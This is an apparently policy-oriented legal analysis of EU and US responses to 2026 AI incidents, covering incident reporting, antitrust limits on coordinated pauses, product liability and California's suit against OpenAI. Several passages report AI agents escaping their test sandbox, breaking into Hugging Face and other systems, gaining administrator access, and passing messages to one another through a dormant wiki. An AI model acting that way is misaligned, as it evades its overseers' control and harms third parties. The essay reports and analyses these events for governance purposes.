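Even if the AI Act covers a model, its provider has to report only serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers and replace credentials, which might count as serious harm to property.

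The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

For two months in the spring, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another, posting about 18,000 times. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the episode into the AI Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). The case shows where that definition is weakest. Hennis also notes that the Code of Practice requires companies to consider "near misses" when they reassess risks. A company must therefore learn from such events internally, although it does not have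 to report each one to the AI Office.

That leaves a lot to the company's judgement. According to Xinhua's report on the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Most of the incidents may have been trivial, but regulators cannot check that unless companies report them.

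### When OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), but the timing is less certain. On 31 July a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had told the Commission about their incidents "before they become public". The fullest account of that remark is *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost of unclear origin, so it deserves some caution. Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI* confirms the contact, but not that the companies told the Commission before the incidents became public.

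If the official was right, OpenAI most likely told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, because OpenAI says it did not connect its models with the intrusion until 20 July, and it made its announcement the next day. In that case, "public" must refer to OpenAI's announcement, not to Hugging Face's five days earlier.

This would put the first contact well within the Code's five-day limit, which ran to 25 July. But an informal call may not count as an incident report, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has given a date for the formal report. It is also unclear when the five days began. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published account credits its own alert. If Hugging Face had told OpenAI before 20 July, the five days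 would have started earlier.

News reports also conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis take this report to be about the wiki. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, and journalists may have misunderstood him. Euractiv adds that OpenAI filed no report on a third episode, involving the software registry RubyGems, and suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly.

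According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the AI Office found the documents that both companies provided voluntarily insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. The requests cover, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The office therefore seems to believe it has some authority over testing, but no court has yet decided whether it does.

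### Would a single reporting point help?

The Commission's pending Digital Omnibus on data law would let companies report incidents through one EU portal, run by ENISA. A company would enter the facts once, and the portal would pass them to the authorities responsible under each law. The portal would cover NIS2, the GDPR, the equivalent rules for banks, and EU laws on electronic identity and critical infrastructure. The proposal would also limit GDPR reports to breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

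With the portal, Hugging Face could have filed one report instead of two while its engineers were removing an intruder. But the portal would collect details of breaches and unpatched flaws from across Europe, making it an attractive target for spies. The national entry points that the member states prefer would have served Hugging Face almost as well, because NIS2 generally puts a cloud provider under one country's authorities and the GDPR gives a company with an EU base one lead authority. They would help less where a group has subsidiaries in several countries, each with its own NIS2 duties.

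The plan does not cover AI incidents, so a developer would still report separately to the AI Office under Article 55, and the provider of a high-risk system to a market surveillance authority under Article 73. Article 73 itself reduces some duplication. If the provider of a system with a listed high-risk use already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank might therefore report a failure of its credit-scoring system to its financial supervisor under banking rules, and file an AI Act report only if the failure also led to, say, unlawful discrimination.

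The July incident involved both AI and cybersecurity. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew about an attack by unknown AI agents, and OpenAI had the records that would identify them. With a shared reporting system, officials might have matched the two companies' reports even if the companies had never spoken to each other. There is still a reasonable case for keeping AI reports separate, because the AI Office needs information that a cyber response team usually does not, such as the model's version and what its developer had trained it to do.

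That would work only if both companies had to report. The portal would change where a report goes and how many times a company has to write it, but OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that an unreleased model falls outside the AI Act. Lawmakers could add AI incidents to the portal fairly easily while they negotiate the omnibus, but settling the testing exemption would do more to ensure that companies report them.

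## From September 2026: safety cooperation and competition law

Safety rules encourage developers to learn from one another, and the EU's Code of Practice recognises that sharing test methods saves effort. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they produce or how fast they improve their products. After the July intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their records with little legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, might have broken competition law if they had agreed to hold back their next models until both had better containment.

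In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

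| Cooperation | Example | Legal exposure | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on threats | Google warns OpenAI about a prompt that gets past several companies' safeguards | Low | Adding launch dates, prices or other business plans |
| Agreeing common test methods | Developers use the same hacking tasks and score them the same way | Usually modest | Shutting out a rival, or agreeing that nobody will test more strictly |
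| Agreeing to slow or limit development | Developers promise not to train a larger model before next July | High | Binding terms, monitoring and penalties |

A conversation can easily move from the top row to the bottom one. If Google adds that the flaw has delayed its next model from March to June, OpenAI learns that it has three more months to respond. Companies can reduce this risk by having engineers exchange technical details without discussing release plans.

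### Why an effective pause is the riskiest kind

Felstead examines a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work on any that failed. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. But a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A binding agreement solves that problem but could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The terms that would keep companies to a pause, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of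 an illegal agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. The scale may be different, but bad engineering also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, such as those who use a badly designed bridge.

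### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

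According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report, the subscribers allege that the companies reduced the value of a subscription by agreeing to slow down. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The subscribers object to rivals privately arranging a slowdown, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

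The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December. The subscribers will probably struggle most to prove an agreement. Supporting a rival's essay in public is some evidence of one, but Huamani's report mentions no agreed speed, start date or way of checking compliance. The subscribers must also show what they lost, which means estimating how good a $20 chatbot would have become without the agreement.

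Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States normally receives three times its losses. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $10, the companies would owe $300 million. Felstead adds that a company's lawyers must consider follow-on class actions and cases by state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement policy does not bind.

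### Waiver, guidance or statute

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay, as Huamani reports, asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work need not wait for an exemption or legislation. Both may be right, because companies can already do a good deal of sharing and testing, but a joint slowdown would need legal protection. A waiver for conversations might not provide that protection, because it would not necessarily cover an agreement reached during them.

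The request has met strong political resistance. Senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

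Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason not to let the companies set the pace, whatever their motives.

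In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities for safety reasons needed special protection. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another would have accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

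Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter could reassure developers who want to build a common hacking test. It would be much less useful for a pause, because it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. One expert warned that agencies should not weigh harm to competition against other social benefits, because the *Professional Engineers* judgment may forbid it and accepting one such benefit could lead agencies to consider many others.

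According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the department and the FTC are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead would like the new version to say when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely to pass soon. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of capability, complying would not be a conspiracy.

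Amodei has since moved in that direction. His November essay proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. A law would also answer Karpf's objection, because elected officials would set the limit. The signatories of the White House Accord promised controls and audits, but not a slower pace.

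### What EU law would allow

A pause agreement would be no easier to defend under EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the competition authority need not prove that it affected the market. A promise by the leading developers to stop training larger models would probably count as such a restriction.

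Unlike the per se rule in the United States, Article 101 still gives the companies a chance to justify such an agreement. They would have to meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

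A six-month pause with a clear safety goal might meet the first two conditions. The companies would find it harder to show that the pause was necessary if each could add the same safeguards without slowing its rivals. An open-ended pause by every leading developer would also risk failing the last condition, though the developers could argue that they still competed on price and existing models.

In a 2021 case about diesel cars, the European Commission distinguished illegal collusion from technical cooperation it accepted. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean exhaust gases better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by using its full potential. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck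 of the cleaning-fluid tank.

By the same reasoning, developers could agree on a common format for reporting dangerous model behaviour, but they could not agree to test no more thoroughly than the Code of Practice requires. An agreement to pause is easier to justify than the car makers' agreement because its purpose is to make products safer. It still restricts technical development, so developers would be wise to ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter first. They would not need a letter to obey an AI Office order to restrict or withdraw a model, because obeying an order is not an agreement between rivals.

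### Do AI duties protect large companies?

Regulation can also reduce competition without any agreement between competitors, if only large companies can afford to comply. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

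OpenAI says its own new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of computing power, so it has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same burden. The July incident showed that the safeguards are needed, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason for lawmakers to ask someone else how to write the rule.

SB 53 limits the problem by reserving its full duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose monitoring cost every such developer $50 million a year:

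| Annual revenue | Covered by the full duties? | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | No | 0% |
| $600 million | Yes | 8.3% |
| $20 billion | Yes | 0.25% |

On these figures, the threshold protects small developers but puts the heaviest burden on companies just above it. The real difference would be smaller, because a company that trains fewer models has less to monitor. Lawmakers could reduce it further by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

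The EU's duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of a developer's revenue. Few small companies can afford to train such models, so the effect on competition is probably limited. The argument that regulation favours large companies is stronger for high-risk systems. A ten-person vendor of hiring tools must meet the same core requirements as a multinational, although its forms are shorter and its maximum fines are lower. Article 53 helps a little by requiring large model developers to give that vendor information it could not produce itself.

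Some critics expect regulation to have the opposite effect on the AI companies. Huamani reports that President Trump questioned why the companies wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Nobody has yet shown either effect in practice, since the main frontier laws are little more than a year old.

### Does the DMA cover AI?

The DMA's rules for gatekeepers apply to listed "core platform services", including search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. LexBlog noted that, as of December 2025, AI was not a separate category, partly because companies can build it into many different services. The list does include virtual assistants, and a chatbot might also count as a search engine.

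The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA in August 2026, but designation under the DMA needs a separate decision. The DMA presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if one of its listed services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three financial years in a row. ChatGPT's search function has far more than 45 million users, but OpenAI launched it only in late 2024. The Commission can still designate a company that does not meet these criteria after an investigation.

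In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether the DMA should cover the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, on which many AI developers depend. The next month it opened two AI cases under ordinary competition law. One concerns Meta's limits on rival AI providers' access to WhatsApp, and the other concerns Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI.

The DMA can require companies to share data that privacy law requires them to protect. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper's search engine must give competing search engines its data on queries, rankings, clicks and views, after anonymising any personal data. Removing names is not enough, because a search that combines a rare disease with a small village may identify one person. Google could withhold every query that only a few people have made, but a new search engine would benefit most from data on unusual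 queries, because it has received so few of them.

If the Commission treated a chatbot as a search engine, it would also have to decide what counts as a "ranking" in a written answer. Sharing the chatbot's answers could help a rival train its own model to imitate it, without stealing any parameters. The AI Act's security duties protect the parameters, but a copy made this way could have many of the same abilities and none of the safeguards. Sharing only the websites the chatbot cited and the links users opened would carry less risk.

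The Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR in October 2025. *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's data protection authority (AZOP), says the guidelines explain, among other things, when users have validly consented to a gatekeeper combining their data across services. This matters for a company that wants to train one model on posts from two social networks. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from doing so. It took the preliminary view that putting both sets of posts into training data did not "combine" them, because Meta did not link the records of individual users.

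### When competition and data authorities must consult

Competition authorities may also have to interpret the GDPR. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook's owner (now Meta) to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and outside websites unless those users freely consented. It treated Facebook's terms as an abuse of the company's dominant position, partly because it found that they broke the GDPR. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether the terms broke the GDPR.

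The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse. The authority must first check whether a data protection authority or court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If one has, the competition authority cannot contradict that ruling on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions about competition. If it has doubts, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority. It may continue alone if it receives no answer within a reasonable time.

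Suppose a dominant chatbot provider made users accept training on their private conversations. The Bundeskartellamt could investigate whether this was an abuse of dominance. If Ireland's data protection authority had already found the training lawful, the Bundeskartellamt would have to accept that finding, but it could still examine whether the provider had used its dominance to impose unfair terms. If both authorities imposed fines, they would have to respect the rule against double punishment.

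The Court also held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance may make it harder to show that users chose freely. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on competition law and the GDPR that could develop this point. At an event on 15 October 2026, the EDPB (2026) asked companies and others how a lack of realistic alternatives should affect consent, whether data protection should influence merger decisions, and what kinds of exchange between authorities would be most useful.

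None of the questions mentioned the AI Act. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to make a yearly report of information relevant to competition, which is too slow for an ongoing investigation. If a competition authority needed to know whether a developer's safety reasons for refusing access to its model were genuine, it would have to rely on the authorities' general duty to cooperate when asking the AI Office.

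## November and December 2026: liability for harm from AI

The EU's AI Act gives the people it protects no right to damages, whereas a subscriber who wins an American antitrust case can collect three times her losses. If a manufacturer breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems and a patient dies, the manufacturer may have to pay a large fine, but the money goes to a public budget, not to the patient's family. People can complain to an authority and demand an explanation of some decisions. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, but any compensation has to come from another law.

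The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face, relying on laws much older than the state's frontier AI statute.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on compensation to accompany the AI Act. One became the new Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue under national fault rules, which normally require a claimant to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the claimant's loss.

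AI makes it especially hard to prove that a breach caused the harm. Suppose a vendor trained a hiring tool mostly on men's CVs, in breach of the AI Act's data requirements, and the tool rejects a woman. Even if she can prove the breach, she still has to show that better data would have changed her score.

The proposal would have let a court order the vendor to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and presume a breach if the vendor refused. Once the claimant had established a breach, the court would have presumed that it caused the tool's output, if this was reasonably likely. The vendor could have rebutted either presumption. The claimant would still have had to show that the low score was the reason she did not get the job, and national law would have had to recognise that kind of loss.

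The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025 in its work programme for the year, as IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* records. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. *New product liability risks for AI products*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, calls the decision understandable because the withdrawn directive's scope was limited, but points out that the directive would have covered purely financial losses and claims by companies. The surviving directive covers neither, so the rejected applicant lost more from the withdrawal than someone with a physical injury did.

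### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so this is strict, or no-fault, liability. The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether the original directive covered software.

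The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product. Its recitals add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Other companies can become manufacturers too. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* warns businesses about putting their own name on someone else's AI product or substantially modifying it. Under the new directive, a change can count as substantial if it increases the danger and was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, however little computation it took. A company that makes such a change and then puts the altered model on the market is probably liable as a manufacturer. This may make up for the AI Act's leniency towards companies that use little computation to fine-tune an open model so that it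 stops refusing harmful requests.

Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result.

Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The user could reply that the product is the software that produced the answer and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The user's argument seems better, since a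 developer can test and correct a chatbot in ways a printer cannot correct a newspaper, but the Court has not decided the point.

Compensation is available only to people, not companies, and only for certain harms:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work or it is the defective product itself
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

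A successful claimant can recover financial losses that follow from these harms, such as wages lost after an injury, and sometimes compensation for pain. Financial loss without such a harm is not grounds for a claim, and neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they never put the product on the market or into service, or if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence could matter a good deal for models whose abilities surprise their developers. However, it takes into account knowledge throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that can still update its model cannot rely on what people knew at launch.

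Even if this directive had applied in July, Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company, its servers are business property, and the prototype was never on the market. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary negligence or computer-crime law.

### Does breaking the AI Act prove a defect?

If an AI scanner misses a patient's cancer, the miss alone does not prove a defect, since every scanner misses some tumours. If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the material in a form she can understand.

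The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds this evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage she suffered. The last condition connects the directive to the AI Act. Bonneville's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* lists breaches of the AI Act among the triggers, and Freshfields describes the Act's safety rules as the benchmark for liability.

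This works well for the scanner. Suppose it misses 10% of tumours in most patients but 25% in women under 40, because the manufacturer trained it on too few images of them. That would breach the AI Act's data requirements, which exist partly to prevent such errors, so the court would presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

The second presumption could decide a patient's case. The scanner misses 25 of every 100 tumours in younger women, and it would probably have missed 10 of those even with good data. The breach therefore explains 15 of the 25 misses, or 60%. In a country with a high standard of proof, a patient might lose without the presumption because her tumour could be among the other 40%. The presumption requires the manufacturer to show that the scanner would have missed her tumour anyway.

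According to one of the recitals, failing to equip a product with legally required logging can support her claim. A failure to register the system in the EU database is unlikely to, because registration is not meant to prevent missed tumours.

The AI Act's duties for such products start in August 2028, so until then a claimant will have to point to a breach of medical device law or use another presumption. For older systems, this may continue after that date because they are exempt, and a manufacturer cannot breach requirements that do not apply to its product.

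More basically, the two laws protect people from different things. Many of the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and schooling, rarely injure anyone physically. An applicant who proves that a credit-scoring system violated every requirement in the Act still cannot rely on the presumption, because the directive does not cover being refused a loan as damage.

Breaches by providers of models with systemic risk raise a different problem. For example, a criminal could use such a model to shut down a hospital's monitors, causing a patient's death. The family might then discover that the provider never tested the model's hacking ability, even though Article 55 of the AI Act requires it.

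The family could argue that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that Article 55 is partly about public safety. But the directive's presumption applies where "the product" breaks a safety requirement, whereas the duty to run tests falls on the developer. The developer could also argue that Article 55 is about harm on the scale of the EU market, not one patient's death. Missing safeguards would be a better basis for the presumption than a missing test, because safeguards are part of the model. Breaking the Code of Practice would not be enough, because the Code is voluntary.

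The developer could not reduce its liability just because a criminal was also to blame. The family would still have to identify the model and link it to the attack, and the developer might argue that the criminal could have used a rival's model. The family's best chance may be a separate rule for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, depending on which the family shows to be likely.

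### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR covers some of what the new directive leaves out. Anyone who suffers financial or non-financial damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller, which can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. The Court of Justice has held that the claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that the damage need not be serious. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse stolen data can count as damage.

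| | Product Liability Directive | GDPR, Article 82 | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | People | People | People and companies |
| Basis of the claim | A defective product | A breach of the GDPR | Fault under national law |
| Losses covered | Those that follow from death, injury, or damage to private property or data | Financial and non-financial | Whatever national law compensated |
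| Would a breach of the AI Act help? | Yes, if the rule was meant to prevent that damage | Only as evidence of a GDPR breach | Yes, as evidence of fault |

Suppose a bank unlawfully lets software alone reject a loan application, and the applicant borrows €10,000 elsewhere at 9% a year when the bank would have charged 6%. She could claim the extra interest, about €300 for the first year, if she can show that a lawful decision would have approved her loan. If the software also lowered her score because of her ethnic origin, discrimination law might give her a second claim.

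Compensation for non-financial harm is often small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of scraped data. At that rate, 50,000 people would together have claims worth €5 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer for €100. Collective actions therefore matter more for these claims than for cases of serious injury.

Some harm, such as an election distorted by invented news stories, has no claimant. Hospitals across Europe would also recover nothing if they had to spend more on security because AI has made hacking easier, since no single developer caused the expense and the directive excludes companies' losses. Only a public authority can realistically act on such harm, and California has made the most ambitious attempt in the United States so far.

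### California sues OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees. His office announced it in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

The complaint relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Nuisance law lets public officials act against conditions that endanger or interfere with a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air.

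The unfair-competition argument is largely about OpenAI's alleged assurances to users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The California Attorney General alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the intrusion that its agents had already escaped. The complaint also describes attacks on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own systems, where agents obtained administrator-level access.

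The nuisance argument concerns danger to others, and the complaint says that people and organisations who depend on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

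OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This is a fair complaint about the state's choice of target but a weak defence, because if every lab knew about the problem, the July intrusion was easier to foresee. American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs did not have them.

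The complaint's title lists four remedies: abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Abatement means removing the danger or paying to have it removed, and an injunction would order OpenAI to change its conduct. Barmann writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the title does not list them. Civil penalties go to public funds, so they would not compensate Hugging Face.

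The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations, since the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, the maximum would be about $200,000. If it counted a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

### Why California did not use its frontier AI law

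The complaint's title does not list SB 53, which probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. SB 53 does penalise developers that break their published safety frameworks or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its remedy is a fine, and the state would have to link the statements to the law's narrow definition of catastrophe. Under the older laws, the state can seek an order requiring safer testing without proving a risk of 50 deaths.

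State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers the law strong but says the work is not finished, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The lawsuit supports both points. SB 53's reporting rules failed to capture the most important incident of the law's first year, but the state could still act under general law. SB 53 may also make such suits easier, because it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and a deception claim needs a promise that can be compared with the facts.

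General law is less predictable, though. California won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, saying the lower court had stretched the law too far. The California court will have to decide whether a risk to computers in general is a nuisance when there are few known victims. It will also have to decide what safe testing requires, and neither statute sets a technical standard.

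Other states are using old laws as well. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's dangers to users, the first such suit by a state, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The 15 attorneys general who warned OpenAI in August also told it to keep all material related to the Hugging Face intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Preserving that material would help anyone who later sued.

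### The federal inquiry

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

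On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long. A person familiar with the demands said they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

The request for marketing material alongside incident records suggests a theory like California's, that the companies promised more safety than they delivered. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI statute. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court judgment made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. An order to change testing practices is more likely than compensation.

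### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if no one could prove a defect. American courts already apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed extending it to some advanced AI, requiring developers to carry insurance, and awarding extra damages after smaller incidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe.

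The main argument for strict liability is that a developer knows its own tests better than any court does. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to buy every safeguard worth its cost, including ones no regulator had thought of. Victims would also not have to prove what went wrong inside a model that even its developer may not fully understand.

Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when the damage could exceed its assets. Suppose a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is €100 million. A developer with assets of €50 billion can lose only that amount, which makes its own expected loss €5 million. It would save money on average by skipping a €15 million safeguard that would remove the risk.

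Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake, and an insurer might inspect the developer's testing before setting a price. Nuclear plant operators in the United States work under a roughly similar system. They must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps their liability. The Product Liability Directive leaves nuclear accidents to international treaties where these apply. Even with €16 billion of added cover, the expected loss for the developer in the example would rise to only €6.6 million, far below the price of the safeguard.

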